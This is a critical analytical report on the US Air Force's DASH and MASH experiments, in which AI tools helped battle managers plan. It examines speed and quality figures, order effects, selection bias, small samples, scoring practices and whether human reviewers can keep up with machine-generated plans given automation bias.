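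Real errors are probably not independent. If all three tools fail on the same ten difficult problems, 90 of the 100 plans are right, compared with only 70 if no two tools fail on the same problem. Shared data makes failures more likely to coincide, because a wrong position for the patrol boat would affect all three tools. The crew would then see fewer bad plans, but they would have less reason to suspect a mistake because the tools' outputs would still be consistent.

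The drifting ship shows how a small omission in one tool can lead to a dangerous plan. Suppose company A's tool leaves out the rule against entering the missile area and lets the towing window run until 22:00. Company B's tool then accepts the civilian salvage tug, which arrives at 20:00, and ranks it first because it is built for this work. Company C's tool gives the tug an escort, a jammer and enough fuel to get home. The second and third tools have processed their data correctly, but the detailed and convincing plan they produce would send a civilian crew within range of enemy missiles.

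A later tool could catch this error if it checked the rules of engagement instead of relying on the BattleEffect. Operators can also correct results between steps. If such checks removed half the errors at every step, each step would be 95 percent right and the chain about 86 percent. Omitted options are harder to catch. If the first tool never proposes a tow, the second has no tow to match, the third has none to plan, and nothing on the screen shows that an option is missing.

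The Air Force has not published error rates for the MASH tools, either separately or in sequence. It also has not said whether operators reviewed each step or only the finished plans.

### Developers, airmen and Guardians

Six industry teams and one from ShOC-N built the software. The Department of Defense first published its call on 12 February 2026, which gave companies 30 days before the 14 March deadline. The 10 March version was a late revision.

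Carlos Dye, who led the ShOC-N developers, said they drew on their own operational experience. They designed their software to do most of the data processing and leave the final tactical decisions to the operator.

The Space Force was a partner in DASH 3, according to ExecutiveGov's *US, Allies Test AI-Enabled Human-Machine Teaming in Coalition Battle Management Sprint*, but MASH was the first experiment in the series in which Guardians operated the tools. They worked in the same teams as Air Force battle managers and told the developers where the software's reasoning failed. One of them, First Lieutenant Abby Warner, came from an electromagnetic warfare squadron. Someone with that background may notice a useless jamming plan that an air battle manager would accept, which helps when the software proposes effects from every domain.

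Warner said that the two services had similar "decision-making headaches" and that software services based on the Transformational Model adapted quickly to space operations. Ohlund told DefenseScoop that the timelines and distances differ but the need for fast, coordinated decisions is the same. Both remarks support the claim that the model holds in any domain, but only in general terms. Firefighters and surgeons also need fast, coordinated decisions, but the same software would not suit both. Separate scores for air and space problems would be better evidence because they would show whether the tools worked equally well on both.

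Lieutenant Colonel Corey Ellsworth, who leads integration for the Cross-Functional Team, called the software "directly translatable" to the Navy, the Marine Corps and the Army. None of those services is known to have operated the tools at MASH, but the Air Force hopes to invite them to later experiments.

### Five or six taskings in the time of one

The only figures on a crew's performance come from Captain Adam Sochia, an air battle manager. He said that a week earlier his team had needed 50 minutes to an hour to complete one tasking (an assigned job), but that with the software it completed five or six. If he meant in the same amount of time, each tasking took between 8 and 12 minutes with the software.

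This is one officer's estimate, but unlike most of the figures from DASH 2 and DASH 3, it measures the work a crew finished with the software's help, including the time people spent reading and deciding. His five-fold or six-fold gain is close to the seven-fold improvement at DASH 1 and far below the 400-fold difference in output rates at DASH 2. The smaller gain makes sense because, if the tools needed a minute or two in total, people accounted for most of the remaining 8 to 12 minutes, and even faster software would hardly help.

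Sochia also called the software's options accurate, but the Air Force did not publish an evaluators' score with his account. That score matters because producing six taskings an hour is much less useful if two of the plans would fail.

Ohlund told DefenseScoop that data analysis was "ongoing". He said the initial trends resembled those of the earlier sprints, with much faster decisions and potentially many more viable options for commanders. The Air Force does not appear to have published results from that analysis. Henley's September account of the July sprint covers the orchestrator again but gives no figures from MASH.

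Frost also claimed that linked tools give a far better outcome than isolated ones. This is plausible, since a crew using three separate programs would have to copy results from one to the next, which takes time and introduces mistakes. But nobody has reported a trial in which crews used the same three tools both linked and separately. Such a trial would also show whether errors passed from one linked tool to the next offset some of the time saved.

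### How much of the second-week gain could be practice

Frost credited the developers' quick changes for what she called "a remarkable increase" in the number and quality of courses of action in the second week. But the operators also had another week to learn the tools, the scenario and each other's habits. Guardians and airmen who had never worked together would probably have improved even if the software hadn't changed.

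As at DASH 1, practice is unlikely to explain all of Sochia's gain, but it could explain part. For example, if the team needed 55 minutes for a tasking at first, would have needed 40 after a week of practice without the software, and needed 10 with it, then practice would account for 15 of the 45 minutes saved and the software for 30. The software would have made the team four times faster, rather than five and a half times.

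It is harder to tell how much of the increase Frost reported came from practice, because she gave no numbers. Practice could easily account for all of it if the teams submitted 20 percent more plans in the second week, but not if they submitted five times as many.

Some of what operators learn through practice, such as when to distrust the matching tool, would also carry over to a real fight. Remembering where the patrol boat was hiding would help only in the same scenario. To separate the effect of practice from that of the software, the organisers could give the finished tools to a crew that had not seen the scenario.

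## The July 2026 sprint: positioning and supplying forces

The July 2026 sprint again covered a single decision function, Posture and Sustain Assets (PSA), which concerns the readiness of the whole force rather than individual problems like the drifting ship.

### Gaps, trade-offs and counter-moves

A procurement site's summary of the Air Force Research Laboratory call does not define PSA's three tasks, but their names are fairly clear. Gap analysis means looking for when and where the forces will be unable to do what the commander expects. Trade-off evaluation is needed because filling a gap usually means taking something from elsewhere. Counter-move assessment means considering how the enemy might respond.

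The plan for the drifting ship needs a tanker at 16:00 to refuel a jamming aircraft and a reconnaissance aircraft. Suppose, again with invented details, that the only available tanker is supporting two fighters patrolling over an airfield in the north. The tanker needs an hour to fly each way and 15 minutes to refuel each aircraft. The fighters can patrol for 90 minutes after refuelling.

If the tanker refuels the fighters and leaves at 15:00, it can finish near the ship at 16:30 and return at 17:30. But the fighters have to go home at 16:30, and a fresh pair would arrive short of fuel and need the tanker too. This leaves the airfield without fighter cover for an hour. Refuelling only the jamming aircraft would shorten the gap to 45 minutes, but the crew would lose its early warning of an attack by the patrol boat.

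To compare these options, the crew must put the ship and the airfield on one scale. Suppose the commander counts the loss of the ship as 1 and the loss of the airfield as 2, and that an attack on the airfield succeeds only if the fighters are away. The last three columns give the expected loss for different hourly chances of an attack.

| Use of the tanker | Chance of saving the ship | Airfield uncovered | Loss at 2% | Loss at 8% | Loss at 20% |
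|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay in the north | 60% | Never | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Refuel both aircraft near the ship | 80% | 60 minutes | 0.24 | 0.36 | 0.60 |
| Refuel only the jamming aircraft | 78% | 45 minutes | 0.25 | 0.34 | 0.52 |

For example, refuelling both aircraft leaves a 20 percent chance of losing the ship, which contributes 0.20. A 2 percent chance of losing the airfield adds 0.04, for a total of 0.24. Refuelling both is the best choice when an attack is very unlikely. If the chance of an attack is 8 percent, the crew should refuel only the jamming aircraft, and if it is 20 percent, the crew should leave the tanker where it is.

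The answer also depends on how bad the commander considers each loss. If losing the airfield were no worse than losing the ship, refuelling only the jamming aircraft would be the best choice even at 20 percent. Software can do this arithmetic instantly, but somebody has to enter those judgments first.

The problem is harder because moving the tanker may change the chance of an attack. An enemy who sees the tanker leave could work out when the fighters will run short of fuel. If this raises the chance of an attack from 2 to 20 percent, refuelling both aircraft goes from the best choice to the worst. A tool that assumed a fixed probability of attack would not account for this change.

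### Did the sprint test this function?

The official sources conflict on what the teams built. A photograph caption by Henley, dated 23 July 2026, describes tools that "automate target action recommendations and generate rapid courses of action". Those tasks belong to Perceive Actionable Entity and Generate Battle Courses of Action.

The call is better evidence of what the organisers intended. The laboratory put "PSA DASH" in the file name of its briefing for companies. Henley's official article about the sprint also partly fits the call. In it, Lieutenant Colonel Wesley Schultz, who now commands the host squadron, says the scenarios reflected real problems of geography and logistics, which are central to positioning and supplying a force.

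Henley probably reused text from MASH for the caption. Henley's article on that experiment describes the first function in similar words, as recommending actions against a target, and another photograph from the July set still carries a MASH date. Crews in July may also have used some of the MASH tools alongside the new ones, since the orchestrator could connect them. PSA was therefore very likely the main function in the trial, but may not have been the only one.

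### The crew, the scenarios and the live measurements

Schultz said the organisers had designed the scenarios to challenge "operators and engineers alike". The Guardian-led crew also had to cope with the changing rules of engagement.

A change in the rules of engagement can change how many forces a crew needs, even if no aircraft has moved. Suppose the fighters over the northern airfield may at first shoot at any hostile aircraft on radar, but a new rule requires pilots to identify each aircraft by eye before firing. They now have to fly much closer to each intruder, so one pair may no longer be enough to protect the airfield. A good PSA tool would report a gap as soon as the rule changed, even with the tanker still in place.

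The laboratory's live scoring software showed "process execution metrics" for each trial, according to Ryan Hilliard, who leads command-and-control research in the directorate that wrote the software. The Air Force has not published a list of these metrics. The term suggests measures of how the crew carried out the work, such as the time to reach a decision or the number of steps completed.

Such measurements are fairly easy to produce live, because a computer can record when a problem appears and when the crew responds. If a crew took 12 minutes to decide about the tanker without the software and three minutes with it, the display could show the improvement immediately. The measurements are less useful for judging whether the crew chose well, because the assessors would also need to know the commander's priorities and what the crew knew about the enemy.

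Henley writes that the sprint showed human-machine teaming can "significantly accelerate the joint kill chain", the sequence from finding a target to attacking it. But the article contains no decision times, error rates, counts of plans or operator estimates like Sochia's at MASH. It gives less evidence about performance than the official accounts of the four earlier experiments.

### Are air and space decisions equally difficult in the same ways?

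The Air Force announced a scientific conclusion, that the fundamental challenges of command and control are the same in every domain. According to Henley, the Guardian's leadership and analysis by the 711th Human Performance Wing "validated" this "core hypothesis". Frost said the laboratory's data and direct observations confirmed that a battle manager's main cognitive challenges were "domain-agnostic". Major Erik Murdock of the 57th Space Aggressor Squadron, a unit that plays the enemy in space exercises, called the two services' decision-making challenges "identical".

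The organisers observed a mixed crew working on shared problems with shared tools. Edwards reports that Frost's conclusion drew on workload data. This is plausible because the wing had measured workload at DASH 2, but Henley mentions only quantitative data and human-factors analysis. The Air Force has not released the data or said how many Guardians took part.

The mixed crew is good evidence that airmen and Guardians can work together, but weaker evidence about how similar their domains are. If everyone faces the same scenario, similar workloads may only show that the scenario was equally demanding for everyone. Guardians might still face quite different difficulties when they operate satellites in their usual jobs.

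Supply is one difference between the air and space domains. The tanker can return north after an hour, and ground crews can refill it that evening. Most satellites cannot refuel, so using fuel to change a satellite's orbit permanently reduces how much it can move later. Both decisions involve a trade-off, and the same general method could help with both, but a battle manager used to aircraft might easily underestimate how much future movement the satellite loses.

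A stronger test would give both airmen and Guardians air problems and space problems. The assessors could then compare workload, decision times and the kinds of mistakes made. If the underlying difficulties are the same, both types of problem should lead to similar mistakes, such as forgetting a deadline or overlooking a conflict between two tasks.

The test would need enough people, because failing to find a difference in a small group does not show that none exists. Suppose eight people work on air problems and eight others on space problems. Their average workload scores are 60 and 64 out of 100, with a standard deviation of 15 points in each group. The 95 percent confidence interval for the four-point difference runs from about 12 points lower for space to 20 points higher, so the true difference could still be large. The assessors should decide beforehand how large a difference would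 matter, then test enough people to rule out one of that size.

Frost also said that a well-designed human-machine team can "free up an operator's cognitive resources". This claim is easier to test, since testing it only requires comparing the same operators' workload with and without the software. The wing may well already have this comparison.

### Game theory and problems without a perfect answer

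Ohlund said the experiment "focused on game theory" and that future ones would too. Game theory is the mathematical study of decisions in which each side's best choice depends on what the other side does. He wanted to move beyond "simple, reactive scenarios" to ambiguous problems where the crew has to act first and weigh trade-offs without a perfect answer. He did not explain which game theory methods the organisers used, or whether a person or a program played the enemy.

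Such a problem might look like a small game in which the crew has enough fighters to protect either the ship or the northern airfield, and the enemy can attack one of them. Each side chooses without seeing the other's choice. An attack succeeds only against the unprotected target. Losing the ship again counts as 1, and losing the airfield as 2.

If the crew always protects the airfield, the enemy will learn to attack the ship, for a loss of 1 each time. Always protecting the ship is worse, because the enemy will attack the airfield and the loss will be 2. The crew does better by choosing at random, protecting the airfield two-thirds of the time and the ship one-third. The average loss is then 0.67 whichever target the enemy attacks, because an attack on the ship succeeds two-thirds of the time for a loss of 1, and an attack on the airfield succeeds one-third of the time for a loss of 2.

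Game theorists call this a mixed strategy. The crew will often protect the wrong place, but no other strategy guarantees them a smaller average loss in this game.

A single run is therefore a poor guide to the quality of a decision. If the scenario's script sends the enemy to the airfield, a crew that always protects the airfield will get a perfect result, while a crew with the better strategy may lose. The "viable and tactically valid" label from DASH 3 would not help much, since both deployments are workable. In 2024 the assessors judged planning software partly on its "correctness", according to DVIDS, the Pentagon's media service, but neither deployment in this game is correct in every run.

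Assessors could judge strategies by their average results over many runs, but this would take a long time with human crews. If software raised the share of runs without a loss from 60 to 80 percent, a standard statistical test would need about 80 runs with the software and 80 without it to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the improvement. If each run lasted 45 minutes, as at DASH 2, the 160 runs would take 120 hours. A computer could simulate thousands of runs overnight, but the results would depend on how well its programmers had modeled the enemy.

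A panel of experienced officers could instead judge each crew's reasoning by what the crew knew at the time, without having to penalise the crew for bad luck. But officers may disagree about how much risk to accept, so the assessors would need several independent judges and a record of how often they agreed. A commander could also help by setting the relative value of the ship and the airfield before the run.

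Missed decisions are also harder to count in proactive problems. In a reactive scenario, the assessors can list the events that require a response. In a proactive one, the crew could reposition the tanker at any time during the afternoon, or sensibly leave it where it is. If keeping the fighters in place discourages an attack, the crew's best decision leaves the assessors with no event to score.

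The next experiment might show how the organisers deal with these difficulties. In an interview with SIGNAL Media after DASH 3, Finney expected three events in 2026, beginning in May. DefenseScoop reported after MASH that the wargames would continue through the rest of the year. But as of early December 2026, the Air Force does not appear to have announced or described another DASH or MASH event since July.

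## What the published numbers can and cannot show

The Air Force has published speed figures for four of the five experiments, but only DASH 3 has separate quality scores for people and software. Nearly all the figures come from statements by officials or participants, and what they compare varies between experiments.

| Experiment and function | Comparison | Speed and output | Quality | Data released |
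|---|---|---|---|---|
| DASH 1: Perceive Actionable Entity | Crews with software against crews alone for speed, software against crews for the rest | Decisions 7 times faster, 3 times as many valid solutions | Errors on par | Ratios only |
| DASH 2: Match Effectors | Software against crews | 16 to 400 times faster, depending on the method of counting; 30 times as many options | Officially on par, but Claude said that not all the plans were viable | Two tools' output and one tool's success rate |
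| DASH 3: Generate Battle Courses of Action | Software against crews | Under 1 minute against about 19 | 97% for the best tool against 48% for people | Two times and two percentages |
| MASH: all three functions | A crew with software against the same crew a week earlier | 5 or 6 taskings in the time of one | No score | One officer's estimate |
| July 2026: Posture and Sustain Assets | Runs with companies' software against baseline runs | No figure | No score | None |

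### Speed is consistent and quality is not

In all four experiments with published figures, software made the work much faster. Gains this large are unlikely to be due to chance, but even a bad program would be fast, and it could also produce the 30-fold rise in options at DASH 2. The three-fold rise at DASH 1 is more impressive because it counts only valid solutions.

The most useful speed figures are the seven-fold gain at DASH 1 and the five-fold or six-fold gain at MASH, both for crews working with the software. A gain of roughly this size is a reasonable guess for a crew in this kind of simulation.

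The quality results are much less consistent. At DASH 2, about 70 percent of one company's recommendations were viable and valid, compared with the 97 percent at DASH 3. The difference does not establish progress, because the two tools did different jobs on different problems. Ohlund also chose the first figure as an example of a fault that was easy to fix and the second because it was the best.

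The human results also changed. Crews made errors about as often as the software at DASH 1 and DASH 2, but more than half of their plans failed at DASH 3. The task at DASH 3 was different and the problems were harder, which presumably explains the change better than a loss of skill would. Scores from different sprints are therefore hard to compare.

The DASH 3 figures support the claim that one tool, given carefully prepared data, wrote workable plans for unfamiliar problems faster and more reliably than the people who took part. Breaking Defense's headline reports a broader claim by the Air Force, that AI tools "outperform human planners". To support that, the Air Force would need results from more tools and crews, and on more ordinary problems.

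### Practice helps crews and programmers

At DASH 1, DASH 2 and MASH, the crews worked without the software first and with it later. Any skill they gained in between therefore adds to the software's apparent benefit. Researchers call this an order effect and usually control for it by having half the crews work in the opposite order.

Suppose software halves the time a decision takes, and practice cuts it by a fifth. Crew A starts without the software and takes 10 minutes per decision, then takes 4 with it. Based on crew A's times only, the software seems to make people 2.5 times faster. Crew B starts with the software and takes 5 minutes, then takes 8 without it. The two crews together average 9 minutes without the software and 4.5 with it, which gives the correct answer of twice as fast.

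A sprint can't easily use this design, because the software does not exist on the first day and the developers need to watch a crew work without it. The organisers could instead bring in new crews for the final trials and let half of them start with the software.

Ohlund told SIGNAL Media that the organisers of DASH 3 rotated the operators and mixed junior people with senior ones. Rotation makes it less likely that one tool looks good because it had the strongest operator, but it does not remove the effect of practice unless some operators also work unaided late in the sprint.

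The order effect may have been larger in the July 2026 sprint. Henley reports that Hilliard described the laboratory's software as scoring the baseline runs and "the baseline runs with vendor solutions". If Hilliard meant that crews repeated the same scenario with the companies' tools, the crews could also have remembered where problems would arise.

Developers also got practice at DASH 2, where they tested their code in one simulation after another and could fit it to that particular kind of fight. A tool might end up relying on enemy fighters always coming from the east, for example. It would then do well in the final trial but badly in a war where they come from the north. The best check is a final scenario that differs in ways the developers could not have predicted.

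### How the best of six tools can look better than it is

At DASH 3 the Air Force compared the best tool with humans as a group. The top score among several tools on a short test is usually partly due to luck, and the shorter the test, the more luck contributes.

Suppose six companies each bring a tool that writes 30 plans, and all six tools have the same true success rate, meaning the share of their plans that would be workable over thousands of problems. To score 97 percent, at least 29 of a tool's 30 plans must be workable.

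| True success rate of every tool | Chance that a given tool scores 97% or more | Chance that the best of the six does |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 1% | 6% |
| 85% | 5% | 26% |
| 90% | 18% | 70% |
| 95% | 55% | 99% |

If all six tools have a true rate of 90 percent, the best of them will probably score at least 97 percent through luck. Over repeated tests, the top score would average about 96 percent. With 300 plans from each tool, that average would fall to about 92 percent, because luck affects scores less in a longer test.

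The organisers can correct this by using one set of problems to choose the winner and a new set to measure its performance. In this example, the winner would score about 90 percent on the new problems.

The best tool at DASH 3 was probably much better than the crews at these problems, even if its true rate was closer to 90 percent than to 97. Luck in the top tool's score can't explain the whole gap between its 97 percent and the crews' 48 percent. If all six tools had a true rate of 70 percent, the best would reach 97 percent only about once in 500 contests.

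Reporting only the best crew would inflate the human score in the same way. If six crews each wrote 20 plans and each had a true success rate of 48 percent, the best crew would score about 62 percent on average. Comparing the best tool with the best crew would have been fairer, and the tool would probably still have scored higher.

Ohlund told SIGNAL Media that the staff and the laboratory had read many proposals for DASH 3 and chosen the six companies that seemed to understand the problem best. A typical company's tool might therefore do worse.

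### How many plans, and for how many problems

The Air Force has not published the number of crews, runs or plans for any of the experiments. With the smallest totals that fit the DASH 3 percentages (21 plans by people and 29 by the best tool), the 95 percent confidence intervals would be about 28 to 68 percent for people and 83 to 99 percent for the tool. These ranges do not overlap, so chance would be unlikely to explain the tool's lead even with so few plans, but the lead could be anywhere from modest to very large. With 210 human plans instead of 21, the range for people would narrow to about 41 to 55 percent.

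This calculation assumes that each plan succeeds or fails independently, which is probably wrong. Suppose a tool writes 100 plans for each of three problems and makes an error in interpreting one problem that causes all 100 of its plans for that problem to fail. It scores 67 percent, but without that one error it would have scored 100. The result depends on three problems, not 300 independent plans, so the Air Force would need to publish the number of problems as well as the number of plans. The two tools at DASH 2 that each wrote more than 6,000 solutions had only about 20 problems to solve.

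### Software without its crew

The series is about human-machine teams, but the 97 percent success rate is for software working without a crew. A crew that accepted every plan would match that rate. A crew that replaced a random third of the plans with its own would fall to 81 percent, if its plans succeeded at the human rate of 48 percent. A crew that recognised and repaired the bad plans would do better than the software. The published figures do not show which of these cases is closest to what happened.

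The Air Force probably has some of the missing results. According to the Department of War, the final demonstrations at DASH 2 compared people alone with people using software on speed, quantity and quality. That is the right comparison, but the figures in the same account are for the software's output. Workload data also exist, since a photograph caption by Henley describes specialists from the research laboratory analysing operators' workload on 22 July 2026.

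### Who scores the plans

The organisations that run the experiments also judge them and announce the results, and all have reasons to want the series to succeed. There is no sign that anyone has manipulated the scores, and officials have volunteered some unflattering results, such as the 70 percent at DASH 2. But assessors can favour one side without meaning to, especially when a label like "tactically valid" leaves room for judgement.

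The scoring rules could greatly affect the measured gap between people and software. Suppose people write 100 plans, of which 48 are complete and workable and another 20 would work but leave out a fuel figure that any pilot could supply. A strict assessor would pass 48 and a lenient one 68. Software that always fills in the fuel figure would score about the same with either assessor. The Air Force has not said how its assessors treated such omissions.

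Blind scoring would reduce the problem. Officers who had not taken part would score the plans, which would all be in the same format and carry no sign of who or what wrote them. The Air Force has not said whether the assessors at DASH 3 knew which plans came from software.

At MASH, according to Henley, the operators themselves served as "expert evaluators", with the developers sitting directly behind them. This setup is very good for improving a tool, because the developers hear about a fault within seconds, but it is weaker for evaluating one, since people tend to think well of something they helped to make and may not want to disappoint the developers.

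### The Air Force's case for quick experiments

The Air Force can fairly answer that it was not trying to run a controlled scientific study. Ohlund told Osborn that the 2025 experiments were meant to find out whether AI was ready, how good it was, and whether companies had usable tools or needed to develop them further. The Air Force also uses the sprints to identify requirements for later software.

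Small trials are often enough to identify requirements. If a tool fails to recognise a common type of message, the Air Force has found a requirement, even if the fault appears in only one run. Measuring a precise success rate would require many more crews, which would take more battle managers away from their normal jobs for weeks in Las Vegas.

Moving slowly also has drawbacks. GAO, the US Congress's audit office, found in June 2025 that 79 major Pentagon weapon programmes were expected to take about 12 years on average to deliver their first capability. It recommends developing and testing complex systems in repeated short cycles, which is roughly how the sprints work.

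The difficulty and stress of DASH 3 were also deliberate, and both sides received the same briefing. That makes the experiment a reasonable test of how people and software cope with unfamiliar problems, but not of how well battle managers plan in general.

Ohlund also told Osborn that "all of the hypotheses" had turned out to be true. This is hard to interpret, because a hypothesis like "AI is ready" can be tested only if someone defines "ready" beforehand. A few weeks earlier, he had told Breaking Defense that none of the companies' tools was ready for operational use. He may have meant only, when he spoke to Osborn, that the tools were good enough to justify further work, which the results support.

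The error rates from 2025 do not measure how well current AI would perform. Developers built or adapted those tools in about two weeks, or about one at DASH 1, using the technology of the time, and AI models have improved greatly since then. A team starting today would have better models, more knowledge of the decision functions and the lessons of four or five earlier events. But better models alone would not supply missing weather data or settle how to score a plan.

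### Independent reviews and similar tests

No technical report or independent review of DASH appears to be public. In April 2025 GAO reviewed CJADC2 as a whole but did not assess DASH. It found limited awareness across the Pentagon of the lessons from CJADC2 experiments, which could lead different offices to repeat each other's work. GAO also stressed the need to set measurable goals and track progress against them. The laboratory's five questions for DASH 3 are quite measurable, and publishing the answers would help other services and outside critics.

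Park, Shim and Kim (2026), in *Architecture of an AI-Based Automated Course of Action Generation System*, note that several countries are developing military planning software but that security restrictions make its technical maturity hard to assess. The Air Force has less reason for secrecy about the DASH series, which uses unclassified scenarios and approximate weapons data. It may still want to protect companies' results or hide the tools' weaknesses from an enemy, but it could do both and still publish the number of crews, problems and plans.

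A small academic test is more open than the DASH experiments. *Adversarial Course-of-Action Generation* (Vidra, Kapanova and colleagues, 2026) introduces COA-Bench, a public benchmark of 50 invented scenarios, including air-defence suppression and humanitarian evacuation. One program writes a plan for the blue side, another responds for the red side, and formulas score both. Anyone can download the code and repeat the test.

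Blue won 46 of the 50 simulated fights when red had a single response, and 41 when red could draw eight responses and use the best. The blue plans were the same in both cases, so a plan's success depended partly on how many responses the enemy could consider. The Air Force has not said whether its assessors tested the DASH 3 plans against an enemy who adapts. A workable plan to tow the drifting ship, for example, might fail if the patrol boat moved into the tug's path.

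Vidra and colleagues also found a fault in their own test. The program stored a setting meant to change how each scenario was framed but never used it, so an experiment on framing showed exactly zero effect. They found the mistake because they could inspect the settings, plans and scores separately, and they corrected it. A similar fault in an unpublished scoring system could go unnoticed for much longer.

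COA-Bench has serious limits, which its developers acknowledge. Its simple scoring formulas might give high scores to plans an expert would reject. The programs tested mostly choose actions at random within set rules, none is a language model, and no people planned the same scenarios. COA-Bench is therefore useful for studying how to test planning software, but it can't confirm or refute the Air Force's results.

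Research on ground combat is at a similar stage. *Autonomous generation of different courses of action in mechanized combat operations* (2025) concludes that software can produce and assess alternatives quickly enough to support some decisions during an operation. It does not settle how the software should present its results or how a commander would work with it.

The closest figure from a working headquarters comes from a vendor's marketing. Scale AI's *Test More Courses of Action (COAs) and Plan 36% Faster* advertises an e-book about Thunderforge, a Pentagon project that uses AI agents to help planners at the US commands for the Indo-Pacific and Europe. Saving 36 percent of the time would cut a 100-hour planning job to 64 hours, making it about 1.6 times faster. The claim deserves at least as much caution as the Air Force's figures. But a smaller gain than the Air Force reported is plausible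 for this kind of work, because a large headquarters also spends time on meetings, coordination and approvals, which faster plan-writing does little to shorten.

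## Can people check the machine's plans in time?

The Air Force's official position is that software proposes plans and people make the decisions. After DASH 3, Ohlund said that humans would still make the final decisions on the battlefield. Claude told Breaking Defense that, for the foreseeable future, a human would have to confirm that the software's plans were viable as well as choose between them.

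The choice between towing the drifting ship and evacuating it depends on the commander's priorities, and a commander with good information might decide in seconds. Checking a plan takes longer because it means finding out whether the tug's route is safe and whether the jamming aircraft has enough fuel.

The person who checks the plans may also not be the one who chooses among them. Ohlund expects battle managers to prepare options for the commander who holds the authority. A general choosing among three plans for a cyber operation therefore relies on a battle manager to have checked them, and most battle managers know much more about aircraft than about cyber operations.

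People cannot check plans at machine speed. Henley reports that Colonel Teina Stallings-Lilly, a deputy director of the Cross-Functional Team, said at MASH that the Air Force and Space Force were moving beyond simple decision support to tools that process information at that speed.

### Fifty minutes of reading for each problem

The two most productive tools at DASH 2 each generated about 300 solutions per problem. A reviewer who spent ten seconds on each solution would need 50 minutes per problem. The software answered 20 problems in one hour, so checking them all would take one person almost 17 hours, and the crew would need 17 reviewers to keep up.

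Ten seconds may be enough to see that a weapon can reach its target, but probably not to check the fuel, the weather and the rules of engagement. If checking each plan took two minutes, a single problem would take ten hours.

Ohlund said that 70 percent of one company's solutions were valid. At that rate, about 90 of the 300 would be flawed, and the reviewer would have to pick them out from 210 valid ones that look much the same.

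This is the worst case, because a crew needs only one plan that works. A reviewer who read the 300 plans in random order and stopped at the first sound one would read between one and two on average. But the reviewer would have to recognise flawed plans, and the errors at DASH 2 were subtle. If the reviewer accepted every sound plan and half of the flawed ones, 70 sound and 15 flawed plans out of every 100 would pass, so more than one in six approved plans would be flawed.

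Shorter lists are much easier to check. A crew that spent a minute and a half on each of the ten plans in Claude's example would finish in 15 minutes, and people took 16 minutes to write three plans. The crew would save almost no time, but it could choose from ten plans instead of three.

### Shorter lists and what they leave out

Developers can reduce the reading in several ways, but each of them moves part of the judgement from the reviewer to the software.

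Ranking puts the most promising options at the top, but the order depends on values that the reviewer may not see. For the drifting ship, software that has to pick one best option must weigh the destroyer's two-hour lead against the tug's better chance of success. If it puts the tug first, a commander worried about the patrol boat may never learn that a faster option existed.

Automatic checks can reject any plan that crosses the missile area or leaves an aircraft without fuel. Suppose a checking program removes 80 of the 90 flawed plans and 10 of the 210 sound ones. The reviewer then has 210 plans, of which fewer than 5 percent are flawed. But the remaining faults are ones nobody wrote a rule for, and they are likely to be hard for a person to notice too. The reviewer also can't restore the ten sound plans without knowing that the program rejected them.

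The software could also show only three plans, so that a reviewer with 15 minutes could spend five on each. If each plan has a 70 percent chance of being valid and their faults are independent, the chance that at least one is valid is 97 percent. If the plans always share the same faults, the chance is only 70 percent. Shared faults are likely, because the three highest-scoring plans will often be near-copies that use the same tug. Showing three different approaches, such as towing, repair and evacuation, would be safer, even if some scored lower.

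Reviewers could also check the parts before the combinations. If the 300 options are every combination of 12 aircraft, 5 weapons and 5 jammers, there are only 22 parts to check. That takes less than four minutes at ten seconds each, and rejecting one weapon removes 60 options at once. Checking the parts alone misses faults in how they combine, such as a suitable weapon assigned to an aircraft that cannot carry it.

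### Automation bias

Even with a short list and enough time, people may accept a machine's suggestion without checking it properly, a tendency called automation bias. It leads to two kinds of error. In an error of omission, a person misses a problem because the machine did not point it out. For example, a crew might overlook the approaching patrol boat because the software raised no alert. In an error of commission, a person follows bad advice despite evidence against it. For example, a crew might send the civilian salvage tug into the missile area because that option was first on the list.

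In *Does automation bias decision-making?*, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) gave 80 students a simulated flying task with accurate gauges. Some students also had a computer aid that was usually right. When the aid failed to announce an event, students with the aid responded correctly 59 percent of the time, compared with 97 percent for those with only the gauges. When the aid gave a wrong instruction, students followed it about 65 percent of the time, although the gauges contradicted it.

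Students in a laboratory have less training and less at stake than battle managers. But *Automation Bias* (Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, 1998) found similar errors among professional airline pilots, so experience probably does not remove the problem.

A later experiment used a task closer to the one at DASH 2. In *Effects of Imperfect Automation on Decision Making in a Simulated Command and Control Task* (2007), Rovira, McGarry and Parasuraman had 18 people decide which friendly units should engage which enemy targets. One kind of software organised the information, and three others recommended decisions. The software was right either 60 or 80 percent of the time.

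Reliable help made people faster. When the 80 percent reliable software was wrong, people's accuracy fell more if it recommended decisions than if it only organised information. With the 60 percent reliable software, both kinds of mistake reduced accuracy. The researchers advised that if designers cannot guarantee reliable recommendations, they should let users inspect the underlying data.

Eighteen people is a small sample, but the advice applies directly to the DASH tools, which mostly recommend decisions. Some tools at DASH 2 also gave reasons, which helps if an operator can check the facts in them. It helps less when the software has left something out. For example, a tool that ignores cloud can give several true reasons for choosing an infrared weapon, even when cloud would interfere with it.

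Better software may make people less careful, because it is hard to keep reading plans closely after a long run of good ones. At the pace Sochia reported for MASH, a crew completes up to six taskings an hour. If 97 percent of the plans are viable, the crew will see a bad one about every five and a half hours.

Familiarity with AI also affects how much people trust it. For *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), Horowitz and Kahn asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft, with advice from a person or an AI system. People who knew least about AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those who knew a little were more prone to automation bias, and the effect levelled off among those who knew the most. The participants were members of the public, so the result may not hold for military crews. If it does, a two-week sprint could give sceptical crew members enough familiarity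 with AI that they start to trust the software too much.

### Whether operators' trust matched the software's accuracy

Henley said that scepticism was common at the start of DASH 3 and that trust rose steadily as operators used the tools. Nguyen, who had been sceptical, said the tools were user-friendly and saved time, and that the software "didn't replace us" but gave the crew a solid starting point.

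These are good reasons to like a tool, but they don't show that its plans are right, and a fast, pleasant program can still send a tug into danger. Nguyen's attitude seems fairly healthy, though, because an operator who thinks of the output as an "80% solution" expects something to be missing and is likely to look for it. The growth in trust may also have been justified, since developers fix faults during a sprint and the tools should have been better by the end.

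To find out, the assessors would have to compare the plans operators accepted with the plans that were valid. Suppose two operators each review 100 plans, of which 70 are valid. Operator A accepts 95, including 25 flawed ones. Operator B accepts 70, including 5 flawed ones, and so rejects 5 valid ones. A would probably report more trust in the software, but 26 percent of A's accepted plans would fail, compared with 7 percent of B's.

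The Air Force has not published a comparison of this kind, although the laboratory may already have the data to make one.

### What US policy requires of human judgment

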